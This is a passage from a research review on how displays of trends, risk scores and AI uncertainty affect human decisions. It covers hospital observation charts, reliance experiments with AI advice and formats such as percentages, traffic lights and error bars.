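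The better display had more than twice as many variables, and people had at most half a minute to look at it. This counts against the view that displays should show less. The extra figures probably helped because they replaced calculations that viewers would otherwise have had to do. An uncertainty band that can't change a decision doesn't save viewers that work.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the derived values, because the fuller display also arranged them in graphics that made physical relationships easier to see. A plain list of the same 34 numbers might have done much worse. Participants also could only watch, not adjust the valves. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise* (St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente, 2013), people controlled a later version of the simulation. Those with an ecological interface reached their targets significantly faster, even when the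 researchers made the sensors noisier.

### Hospital observation charts

Nurses record vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and temperature on observation charts. Some charts have rows for written numbers, and others have graphs on which nurses draw dots. *Detecting abnormal vital signs on six observation charts* (Horswill, Preece and colleagues, 2010) compared four charts from Australian hospitals with two versions of a new one, the Adult Deterioration Detection System (ADDS) chart. The new chart had a separate graph for each vital sign and coloured bands for abnormal values.

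The 45 doctors and nurses and 44 novices each looked at 48 sets of patient data, with 13 sets of readings per patient. Half the patients had one abnormal reading. Participants had memorised the normal ranges and had to say which vital sign, if any, was abnormal. The existing charts led to 2.5 to 3.3 times as many errors as the ADDS charts.

The professionals made about as many errors overall as the novices, although they were faster on the two charts without colour alerts. *Resolving contentious hospital observation chart design decisions using a behavioural experimental approach* (Christofidis, 2015) reports a later experiment with nurses and doctors who were used to a chart like the worst one. They still made up to 5.4 times as many errors with it as with the ADDS charts.

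The charts also differed in colour, layout and scoring, so the graphs may not explain the difference in errors. The comparison that came closest to isolating the effect of graphs was between a chart with only written numbers and one that graphed three of the vital signs, both without colour alerts. Errors didn't differ significantly between these two charts for either novices or professionals.

Christofidis separated the features by testing eight versions of the ADDS chart with 188 students who had never used a hospital chart. The charts showed readings as either dots or written numbers, and abnormal ranges as either coloured bands on the graph or a separate table. About half of the students also saw early-warning scores, which nurses calculate by giving each reading points for how far it is from normal and adding up the points. The other students saw the letter U, for "unrecorded", in place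 of the scores.

| Design change | Scores missing | Scores present |
|---|---|---|
| Dots instead of written numbers | 2.24 seconds faster, error rate 2.57 points lower | 0.42 seconds faster, no significant change in errors |
| Coloured bands instead of a table | 3.94 seconds faster, error rate 2.24 points lower | 0.69 seconds faster, no significant change in errors |

The written numbers were at the same heights on the graph as the dots, so students could see the trend in both versions. The difference in results shows that digits take extra effort to read, but it doesn't measure the harm from hiding a trend.

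The scores provide a more direct test, because they are a derived quantity that was either present or missing. Students without them were slower and made more errors. The presence of scores accounted for about half of the variation between students in speed and about a fifth in errors. When the scores were present, dots and colours no longer affected accuracy, so one well-chosen derived figure can make other aids less important.

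The experiment's design favored the scores in two ways. The scores were always correct, whereas nurses sometimes miscalculate them, and the students had to find an abnormal reading, which is almost exactly what a score above zero indicates. The result shows that leaving out a figure causes errors when that figure nearly answers the question, which a rate of change seldom does.

None of these chart experiments tested whether people can spot a gradual decline. Each abnormal patient had only one abnormal reading, and when the original data had several in a row, the researchers changed the extra ones to normal values. This made the cases comparable but also removed the kind of worsening that a trend display is meant to show.

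Another experiment in Christofidis's thesis examined how people calculate the scores. They were less accurate when they had to write down interim steps on the chart. Writing things down should have helped if memory were the only source of error, but each extra entry is also another chance to copy or add something wrongly. This is another reason to let software do the calculation.

Hospitals have sometimes removed trend graphs by accident. Patient Safety Solutions points out that some electronic records give staff no easy access to a graph like the one that used to sit on top of a patient's paper chart. The software has all the readings, but a nurse may have to find them and picture the trend.

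Plotting a measurement's history does not remove every error, because people still have to interpret the graph. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which doctors and nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit chose what to do after seeing either standard graphs of a baby's measurements or a written summary of them. They chose significantly more appropriate actions after reading summaries by experts, even though these contained no clinical interpretation. Clinicians who saw the full trend therefore still missed things that an expert could point out in words. Computer-generated summaries were only as good as the graphs.

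### The course of an AI risk score

The experiments so far used physical measurements or simple scores. There is much less evidence on whether clinicians make better decisions when they see how a machine-learning model's risk estimate has changed.

*Mortality prediction with adaptive feature importance recalibration for peritoneal dialysis patients* describes a system that plots a patient's predicted risk of death, from 0% to 100%, at each clinic visit. It also plots blood tests and other measurements, with larger points for those the model weighted more heavily. The paper illustrates the display with the records of two patients. These examples can't show whether doctors who see the risk curve make fewer mistakes.

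*Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned randomised trial of a tool for patients with heart conditions. The tool uses continuous bedside monitoring to estimate the risk of imminent deterioration and displays it to staff. Such a trial can show whether the tool as a whole helps patients. To test whether seeing the course of the risk over time helps, researchers would also need a group of staff who saw only the latest estimate.

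*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, which covers 9,938 patients at Stanford Hospital, has the best clinical result for an AI warning system among these studies. The intervention was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of an emergency team call, transfer to intensive care, or cardiac or respiratory arrest. But this study also didn't compare a plotted score with a single number, so the benefit could have come entirely from the alert and what staff did next.

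Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of clinicians the same model and alerts, but showing only one group the score's history. They would need to count needless calls as well as missed deteriorations, because Owen's participants raised more false alarms when they could see the past values. They would also need to include patients who worsen gradually, and clinicians who have other work to do while monitoring.

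## Does showing uncertainty improve decisions?

Researchers have tested displays of uncertainty more often than plotted risk scores, but their results conflict. For example, pilots with a confidence display had fewer icing-related stalls, while students who sent out uncrewed vehicles did no better with confidence labels. The results conflict partly because the tasks and displays differed. The studies also defined improvement differently.

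### What counts as an improvement

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people in a questionnaire how willing they are to depend on the AI. Reliance is how often people follow the AI's advice, and accuracy is how often their final decisions are right. Measuring appropriate reliance requires two figures, because people can err by rejecting right advice or accepting wrong advice.

In an invented example, a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice that is right 80 times. The table shows what might happen with and without uncertainty shown on the screen.

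| | Without uncertainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong advice rejected (out of 20) | 2 | 10 |
| Advice accepted in total | 94 | 78 |
| Right decisions | 78 | 78 |

With this display, people reject 10 pieces of wrong advice instead of 2, which a researcher counting those rejections would call a success. A researcher measuring accuracy would find no effect, and one measuring trust might well find harm. Whether the display helps in practice depends on the stakes. If accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the total harm falls from 4 + 3 × 18 = 58 units to 12 + 3 × 10 = 42.

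Neither version beats the AI alone, which would have been right 80 times. If the AI is right with probability a, people follow its right advice with probability f, and they correct its wrong advice with probability r, their accuracy is a × f + (1 − a) × r. They do better than the AI alone only if r is greater than a × (1 − f) ÷ (1 − a). People who follow 90% of the right advice have to correct more than 15% of the errors if the AI is right 60% of the time, and more than 90% of the errors if it is right 90% of the time. When people fail to beat a very accurate model, the display may not be the reason.

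*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a fairer standard, which compares the results of people using AI advice with those of the person alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of what the two know. To calculate that combination, researchers must record each participant's answer before showing the AI's advice. The comparison shows how much room there was for improvement. If the best combination would be right 82% of the time and the AI alone is right 80% of the time, even a perfect display could improve on the AI's accuracy by only two percentage points.

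People can also become more confident in their decisions without making better ones, so measuring only confidence can give the wrong idea of what helped. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 master's students to solve puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a visual pattern. The students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation of it. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at first and 3.61 with the AI's answer, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

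### Early evidence of a gain

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) found in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* that uncertainty information made decisions more accurate. In the first of two preregistered online experiments, 445 people read descriptions of individuals and sorted each into one of two classes, such as students who would pass or fail. The cases came from three public datasets on census records, German credit applicants and student performance. One group worked without AI, another saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Each person made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

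People who saw the prediction with its uncertainty were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, and no slower. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. But the gain in accuracy was small and only just significant (p = 0.049). Judging by the test statistics (2.36 for adding the uncertainty and 9.91 for adding the prediction), showing the uncertainty improved accuracy by about a quarter as much as showing the prediction did.

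Very few people did better than the model: seven of the 148 who saw the uncertainty, and two of the 150 who saw only the prediction. If showing uncertainty made no difference, a split at least this uneven among nine people would happen about 18% of the time. In the second experiment, all 600 people saw some form of uncertainty, and 34 did better than the model. The rest would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction.

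Marusich and colleagues point out that their participants had the same information as the model. A participant who suspected an error had no second source to consult. The display may therefore have helped mainly by persuading people to follow a model that was better at the task than they were. This improves decisions without helping people catch the model's mistakes, and a designer could perhaps get the same improvement more simply by telling people to accept the advice.

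The quality of the uncertainty information is another limit. To produce it, the researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case, ran the model on all of them and took the range of probabilities. They then checked these ranges against the true answers, and wrote that without those answers the method would be "reckless and naive". A hospital or a bank couldn't make this check when a new case arrives, because it doesn't have the true answer.

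The check is also weaker than it seems. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Any single prediction on the correct side of 0.5 scores below 0.25, and any on the wrong side scores above it. The scores therefore separate right predictions from wrong ones almost by definition, but they don't show whether the probabilities were calibrated.

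Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, found a clearer gain. They showed 201 people 32 photographs of plants and animals and asked them to choose the right name for each from six options. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestions in order of likelihood. About half also saw each name's probability as a number with a coloured bar.

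| | Accuracy without probabilities | Accuracy with probabilities | AI's first suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 52% | 57% | 59% |
| Plants | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 59% | 63% | 62% |

Before seeing any suggestions, participants were right only 36% of the time. The gain in accuracy from showing the probabilities was significant overall and for plants, which most participants knew little about, but not for animals. Accuracy also varied less among people who saw the probabilities, with a standard deviation of five percentage points instead of nine. This would be expected if the probabilities led more people to choose the AI's first suggestion, although the experiment didn't distinguish AI errors that people accepted from those they corrected.

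The probabilities did not significantly change average confidence, which was 56% without them and 58% with them. Because accuracy rose, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about five percentage points to one. For animals, the probabilities seem to have raised the confidence of people who said they knew little and lowered that of people who said they knew a lot. Lower confidence may have suited the second group, but participants rated their own knowledge, so some may have overestimated it. In the nurse-scheduling study, ward managers became less confident when they saw an uncertainty band, with no sign that they read the forecast better.

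### Probabilities and explanations

Cohen and colleagues then tested whether people recover from an AI's mistakes by rejecting its wrong answer and choosing the right one. They assigned 100 science and engineering students to five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard visual puzzles. One group worked alone. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced it, or a probability for every possible answer. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six of the ten.

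Students who saw the probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors (30 of 80), and those who saw the written explanation recovered from 16.2% (13 of 80). The counts are small because each group had 20 students, and each student met only four errors. Across the four groups with AI support, the differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), so a spread at least this wide would appear in about one experiment in 18 even if the form of support made no difference. The two figures are also the highest and lowest of the four, so comparing only them makes the effect of the form of support look larger.

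The two groups also used different AIs. One group saw answers and explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from early 2025, while the other saw answers and probabilities from DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle. If Claude's mistakes were more plausible than DCNet's, students would have corrected fewer of them whether they saw explanations or probabilities.

The probabilities also showed students which of the eight possible answers the AI ranked second, so a student who distrusted the first answer could switch to the second without solving the puzzle. This might help explain why students who saw the probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, when students working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. A display that showed only the AI's confidence in its first answer, such as "60% confident", would not have offered an alternative.

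Even if the difference in recovery is real, students shown the probabilities also rejected more of the right advice. They followed it 75.8% of the time, compared with 84.2% for students shown the explanation. Because six in ten pieces of advice were right, this lowered their overall accuracy by about 5 percentage points relative to the explanation group. Recovering more often from wrong advice raised it by 8.5 points, for a net gain of 3.5. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups with AI support.

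The order reversed when Cohen and colleagues repeated the test with a different task. 80 students answered ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the AI answers and was again right on six of the ten. The table gives the results of both experiments. The accuracy in its first row is calculated from the other two figures.

| Task and support | Right advice followed | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
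|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students were right significantly more often with the AI's explanation than with any other support, and they were the only group more accurate than the AI itself, which scored 60%. Showing the probabilities did not improve accuracy. Cohen and colleagues note that ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the probabilities seldom helped students spot errors. On the puzzles, by contrast, DCNet often spread its probabilities over several answers. A written argument is also easier to check against a question made of words than against a pattern of shapes.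 The task, the model and the quality of the probabilities all differed between the experiments, so the results can't show which of these caused the reversal.

The paper reports identical test results for differences in recovery and differences in accuracy on the LSAT questions, so one of them is probably a copying error. This hardly matters for the main conclusion, because the accuracy gap between the AI's explanation and everything else is at least 17 points.

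Cohen and colleagues also calculated how a simple rule would have performed on the puzzles. The rule accepts the AI's answer when its first choice has a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. Applied to the responses of students who saw the probabilities, it would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from following right advice more often (95.0% of the time instead of 75.8%), while slightly fewer errors get corrected. Because the rule was applied afterwards to existing responses, the result may overstate its benefit. It still suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that students left unused, mostly by doubting the AI when its high confidence was justified.

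### The AI's record on similar cases

The probabilities a model calculates for itself can be badly wrong, as ChatGPT-5's were, but a record of its past performance doesn't depend on the model's own estimates. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy, the most common approach in practice, did not improve their decisions, which fits McGuirl and Sarter's argument that an average doesn't help people decide case by case. Telling them how the AI had done on earlier cases like the current one improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

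Suppose a model gives a diagnosis with 90% confidence, but was right in only 12 of 20 similar earlier cases. A doctor who is right 75% of the time in such cases has a reason to go with their own judgement. But with only 20 cases, the 95% interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 39% to 78%, which includes the doctor's 75%. The hospital could narrow the interval by counting more cases as similar, but then the record would be less relevant to this patient. The hospital also needs to know how the earlier cases turned out, which can take months and may never happen for patients who leave.

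People in the study made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better, so a questionnaire about understanding would not have shown the benefit. Gurney, Wang and colleagues think people may learn how much to rely on an AI more from seeing its results than from explanations of how it works.

There is less evidence from health professionals. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, gave 101 professionals and advanced medical students AI diagnostic advice with no, moderate or high levels of uncertainty information. Both moderate and high levels gave participants a more accurate picture of how the AI worked and reduced their mental load. The lower mental load is evidence against the view that displays should show less, which predicts that extra information will increase it.

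Jaki and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They found that a better understanding of the AI and a lighter mental load accounted for effects on appropriate reliance. However, they assigned only the displays at random, not understanding or load, so participants who understood the AI well may have relied on it sensibly for other reasons, such as experience. The researchers recommend a moderate amount of uncertainty information, partly because a high amount did not make the AI seem more transparent. But perceived transparency didn't account for better reliance, and the high amount helped with both understanding and mental load. The case for moderation is therefore weaker than the case for showing some uncertainty.

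A single answer from a language model can contain many claims, some more doubtful than others, so a designer might highlight the uncertain parts. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared highlighting with two other ways of getting people to rely on such advice appropriately. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and people's opinion of the AI got worse. With a design called Implicit Answer, people relied on themselves more appropriately in both tasks tested, but they needed significantly more time. The extra time may be part of the reason it worked, because it is hard to correct an answer without stopping to think about it.

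### What people think of the AI

The largest of these experiments asked people for their impressions rather than for decisions. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about house plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was correct for some participants and wrong for others. Most also saw an indicator of how reliable the answer was, such as a "high confidence" label, a figure of 85% or 30%, or icons for the chatbot's sources. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated it again.

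The confidence indicators had small effects on participants' first ratings. Those who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence one. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust or overall impression, while the answer's correctness had a very large effect on both.

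The effect of confidence on ratings disappeared after the reveal, as expected, because people who already know the answer don't need a clue to whether it is right. The small effect before the reveal is more informative, since a drop from high to low confidence changed the average rating by only 0.15 points.

Participants also had good reason not to become better judges of the answers, because the confidence indicator carried no information about whether an answer was right. The researchers paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers so that they could measure the effects of confidence and correctness separately. The experiment therefore shows how much a confidence label sways people's impressions, but it couldn't have shown that the label improves their decisions.

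UC Irvine (2025) describes research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers that compared how accurate people thought a language model's answers were with how accurate they really were. People generally overestimated the accuracy, and adding phrases that expressed uncertainty helped them judge it better. This comparison is a more useful measure of perception than a trust rating, and closer to appropriate reliance, because people's estimates can be checked against the model's actual accuracy. However, a person who judges an answer's reliability correctly can still make a poor decision about it.

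*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments on communicating uncertainty, not specifically about AI, and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the experiments found no effect. This answers some designers' worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust a system less, but it isn't evidence that decisions improve. The average effect could also be zero because people trusted good sources more and poor ones less, which would be useful.

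Perhaps the main use of uncertainty is to tell people when to check. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said a confidence indicator would show "how much research I should put in myself". Most experiments don't let participants check, so they must either accept the advice or rely on what they already know. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an exception, in which people judging factual claims could either use the AI's verdict or do more research. According to the decision argument, an interval is useful mainly to people who can find out more, so experiments without that option may miss most of the benefit.

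### Does it help to name the kind of uncertainty?

Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, tested whether people treat aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, differently from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. In their experiment, 240 people predicted health insurance costs with the help of an AI. People relied on the AI significantly less when they saw either kind of uncertainty than when they saw none, and aleatoric uncertainty had the stronger effect.

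Naming the kind of uncertainty does change what people do, but possibly in the wrong direction. If costs vary at random, the same randomness affects both a person's own guess and the AI's prediction, so it is no reason to prefer the guess. A gap in the model's knowledge is a better reason, because the person may have the missing information.

Suppose a model and a person each estimate a patient's expected yearly costs, and we combine their estimates in a weighted average. The model's errors have a standard deviation of $1,000 because of what it hasn't learned, and the person's have a standard deviation of $2,000. The errors are independent and average out to zero. The most accurate combination gives the model a weight equal to the square of the person's standard deviation divided by the sum of the two squares, or 4 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.8. Random variation in actual costs isn't in this formula, so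 if it doubles, both estimates will miss the actual costs by more, but the best weight is still 0.8. If the standard deviation of the model's own errors doubles to $2,000, the best weight falls to 0.5.

Participants may have had a sensible reason for their choice. Some randomness comes from poor measurements of the inputs, and a person with better measurements should rely on the model less. But "random" may also sound worse than "incomplete". People who hear that the data are random could conclude that the AI is guessing, without noticing that they would be guessing too.

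People can rely less on a model without making better predictions, so researchers would need to compare the final predictions with the actual costs to find out whether the labels helped. They would also need to match the amounts of the two kinds of uncertainty, since people should react more strongly to larger errors of either kind.

Asrzad and colleagues also found that communicating uncertainty modestly improved satisfaction and made the system seem more useful, for both kinds, although people relied on it less. A hospital that surveyed its staff after adding such labels would probably get positive feedback, but the survey would not show whether staff had stopped using sound advice.

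A label might work better with an instruction, such as "repeat the test" for a noisy reading or "examine the patient yourself" for a type of patient rare in the training data. But the software would have to distinguish the two cases correctly, or it would give the nurse the wrong instruction.

### What separates the gains from the null results

The clearest difference between the experiments that found gains and the ones that found none is whether the displayed confidence could change the best choice. It can only do so if the AI is more accurate than the person at some confidence levels and less accurate at others. Suppose the labels mean that the AI is right 90% or 60% of the time, as in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment. Someone who would be right 70% of the time alone should follow only the 90% advice, but someone who would be right 55% of the time should follow all of it, so the labels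 don't change what they should do.

The icing display met this condition, since its lowest confidence was 25% and pilots could also judge how the aircraft was handling. An overall accuracy figure can't meet it because the figure is the same for every output. ChatGPT-5's probabilities on the LSAT questions differed too little between its right and wrong answers, and the labels in the chatbot experiment were unrelated to the truth.

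The positive results with census records and photographs probably came instead from people accepting more of the model's advice. Few people in those experiments could outperform the model, so most had little to gain from rejecting its advice and a lot to gain from following it more often. Uncertainty information can help here if high confidence reassures people who would otherwise reject good advice. The model's accuracy limits this kind of gain, and no further gain is possible once people follow the model as often as they should.

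People also have to know how accurate they are. In the example, the person who is right 70% of the time and the one who is right 55% of the time see the same labels and should respond differently, but neither is likely to know their own figure. Without help, the students who were shown DCNet's probabilities were right much less often than the AI, yet they rejected about a quarter of its right answers. Telling operators how often they are right in cases like the current one might be as useful as telling them how often the model is.

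Most of these experiments used students or members of the public who had no information that the AI lacked. Professionals can often get more information. For example, a nurse can talk to the patient, and a plant controller can send someone to look at a valve. They therefore have more to gain from a warning that the model's output is uncertain, if they have time to act on it and the warning appears when the model is likely to be wrong.

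## Which form of display people read correctly

A warning that the model is uncertain helps only operators who read it correctly. Researchers have to test this by asking questions with known answers, such as which day has the widest forecast range, and counting the mistakes. Many studies of display formats instead collect only ratings of how much people like or trust a display.

The table lists eight common forms and a typical way to misread each.

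| Form | What it encodes | Question it answers best | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | One probability | How likely is it? | Taking it as a percentage of something else |
| Verbal label | A range of probabilities | Is it likely enough to think about? | Assuming a different number from the designer's |
| Colour or opacity | A category, or a degree of confidence | Which item needs attention first? | Taking faint for mild and strong for severe |
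| Error bar | An interval around one estimate | How far off could this estimate be? | Treating all values inside as equally likely |
| Shaded band | An interval at each point in time | When is the forecast least certain? | Reading the edges as forecasts |
| Dot plot | Equally likely possible outcomes | How often would it pass my limit? | Taking the dots for real cases |
| Animated outcomes | One possible outcome per frame | How often is A higher than B? | Taking the movement for change over time |
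| Set of candidate answers | Answers the model can't rule out | What else could it be? | Treating everything left out as impossible |

### Percentages and words

A percentage is the easiest form to use with the cost-loss rule because an operator can compare it directly with a threshold, but the operator has to know what it is a percentage of. Knecht (2019), in *Exploring General Aviation Pilots' Response to Graphical Presentation of Probabilistic Weather*, explains that US forecasters define the chance of rain as their confidence that rain will fall somewhere in an area, multiplied by the share of the area that will get wet. A forecaster who is 80% sure of rain over half the area announces 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and a forecaster who is certain of rain over 40% of the area announces the same figure. The chance of rain at a random spot is 40% in both cases, but someone who has to keep every road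 in the area open faces an 80% chance of rain somewhere in the first case and certain rain in the second.

A similar problem came up in a Swedish paper mill. For a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) designed a screen that showed a forecast of pulp brightness after bleaching, with a confidence of 42%. Most of the four operators who tried it took this as the chance that the forecast would match the result. But brightness varies continuously, so that chance depends on how close the result must be to count as a match. If the forecast error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one brightness point, the result will be within 0.55 points of the forecast 42% of the time, within one point 68% of the time and within two points 95% of the time. A designer could accurately show any of these percentages for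 the same forecast.

One operator said the confidence figure meant little without context, and the operators wanted to know whether the prediction fell within an acceptable range of the target. It would be better to show the chance that the pulp will fall within that range, because that figure uses the tolerance that matters to the mill.

A phrase such as "very likely" doesn't give the reader a number. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probabilities they took the panel's phrases to mean. The panel defines "very likely" as more than 90%, but readers tended to place such phrases closer to 50% than the definitions allow. A designer can reduce this misreading by printing the range next to the phrase.

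### Traffic lights against decimals

Colours are quick to find on a crowded screen. *The AMPEL Platform* (2026) describes software for hospital decision aids that colours patient scores by severity and leaves normal scores uncoloured to avoid distracting staff. But colours turn a continuous score into steps. If red starts at 0.50, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 look different, while 0.51 and 0.90 look the same.

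In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) compared colours with numbers in a task that had right answers. The 104 participants played customer-service agents for a Wi-Fi adapter company and chose the best of eight prepared replies to each email. An AI ranked the replies. For each reply, 53 participants saw a decimal score and the other 51 saw a traffic light. Everyone was told that the AI's first choice was right 80% of the time. In two of the ten emails with AI support, the right reply was ranked second.

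| | AI's scores for its first and second choices | Traffic lights | Correct with decimals | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 6 | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Email 9 | 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

Both differences were significant, but in opposite directions. Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light in email 6 discouraged people from choosing the right reply. In email 9, the two yellow lights left the choice to the participant, while the decimals still ranked one reply higher. This is plausible, and it means the experiment tested the designers' cut-offs as much as colour. If red had started at 0.20, the second reply in email 6 would have been yellow as well, and more people might have chosen it.

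Two emails are too few to support a general rule. People also did significantly better with decimals on email 4 (51 of 53 were right, compared with 41 of 51 with lights), even though the AI was right on that email. The researchers can't explain this gap of 16 percentage points, so the gaps on emails 6 and 9 may also be partly due to how the emails were worded. Over all ten emails, people were right 92% of the time with decimals and 91% with lights. Their ratings of how demanding the task was did not differ significantly either.

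### Faint and dark colours

A designer can also use the strength of a colour or the thickness of a line to show confidence. Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025), in *Trusting AI*, showed 147 people scenes from three games, first with a plain AI prediction and then with its uncertainty. In Pac-Man, thicker arrows marked the paths a ghost was more likely to take. In a football game, brighter green marked the shots most likely to score. In Minesweeper, more transparent squares meant the AI was less sure whether there was a mine.

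Participants changed their decisions 56% of the time with the shades of green, 24% with the arrows and 11% with transparency. Each visual cue appeared in only one game, so these results don't show that colour has the strongest effect. The games also offered different numbers of choices: six targets in football, four directions in Pac-Man, and a yes or no in Minesweeper. People changed their minds more often when they had more options, which could explain the order regardless of the cues. The study didn't measure whether the changed decisions were better.

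In a later study, *Shades of Uncertainty*, Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues (2026) kept the predictions the same and changed only the format. They used a model that forecasts whether a patient will develop Alzheimer's disease. The model draws blocks of colour for the first visit and for 6, 12 and 24 months later. Green means normal cognition, blue means mild impairment and red means Alzheimer's. In the binary format, a strip at the edge was black for high uncertainty and empty for low. The continuous format had the same strip and also made uncertain parts of the forecast darker and duller.

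The first experiment had 37 participants, mostly graduate students, who each judged six pictures in each format. The second had ten experts in neurology, brain imaging and dementia research, who saw the same six patients in both formats without knowing that the cases repeated. Participants gave ratings out of ten.

| | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| General participants: trust in each prediction | 7.19 | 6.22 |
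| General participants: perceived reliability | 4.87 | 6.92 |
| General participants: confidence in own decision | 8.70 | 6.83 |
| Experts: perceived reliability | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Experts: perceived trustworthiness | 1.8 | 8.2 |

All five differences were significant. The general participants trusted individual predictions more in the binary format, and some found the continuous pictures blurred or vague. The experts trusted the continuous format more, but both groups were more confident in their own decisions with the binary format.

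The results don't establish the researchers' claim that the experts' higher trust was better calibrated. The continuous format raised trust particularly when the model was most uncertain, which is when a well-informed user should trust its prediction least. The experts may have been rating the honesty of the display rather than the forecast. Their average ratings for the two formats also add up to exactly ten on every measure, with identical standard deviations, as we would expect if they had divided ten points between the formats. In that case, the scores show which format they preferred but not how much they trusted either. The general participants' two confidence averages match those the paper gives for a separate comparison of how much people knew about the model, so one pair may be a copying error.

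The most useful result for accuracy is that experts gave different answers for the same patient in 23 of 66 pairs of answers, or 35%. (Ten experts and six patients should give 60 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain the other six.) If the task was to read the model's forecast, two different answers can't both be right, so at least 23 of the 132 answers, or 17%, were misreadings. But an expert might have had good reason to discount a change that the picture showed as uncertain. The study reports no score against a correct answer, so it can't show which format led to fewer mistakes.

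### Error bars and the HEART interface

An error bar is a line through an estimate that shows an interval around it. For the invented patient with a risk of 0.47 and an error of 0.06, the bar could run from 0.41 to 0.53 (one standard deviation either side) or from 0.35 to 0.59 (the 95% interval). The two kinds of bar look alike, so the reader needs a label to tell them apart. If the error follows a bell curve, the middle half of the 95% bar contains about two-thirds of the probability, but even with a label, people may assume that every value along the bar is equally likely.

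Comparing two bars is harder. Suppose a second patient has a risk of 0.65 with the same error, so their bar runs from 0.53 to 0.77 and overlaps the first patient's. A nurse might conclude that either patient could be at higher risk. But if the errors are independent, the difference of 0.18 has a standard deviation of 0.06 × √2 = 0.085, so the probability that the second patient's risk is higher is about 98%.

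Nourani, Nguyen and colleagues spent 16 months designing an interface with staff of a cardiothoracic intensive care unit (*The HEART Interface*, 2026). It combines error bars with colours and percentages to show the risk of events such as stroke, kidney failure and prolonged ventilation. Complications after heart surgery affect both short-term and long-term survival (Mazhude, Kramer and colleagues, *Predictive Analytics in Cardiothoracic Care*, 2024, on the wider project). Missing data can make the risk scores very uncertain.

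The unit overview shows only coloured labels, from yellow for moderate risk to red for high. It leaves out minimal risks unless their uncertainty means they might be moderate, in which case it shows them in light blue. The page for a single patient gives each risk as a percentage on a coloured bar, with a dot for the estimate and a line for its confidence interval. The bar has a dashed border if the interval spans more than one risk category.

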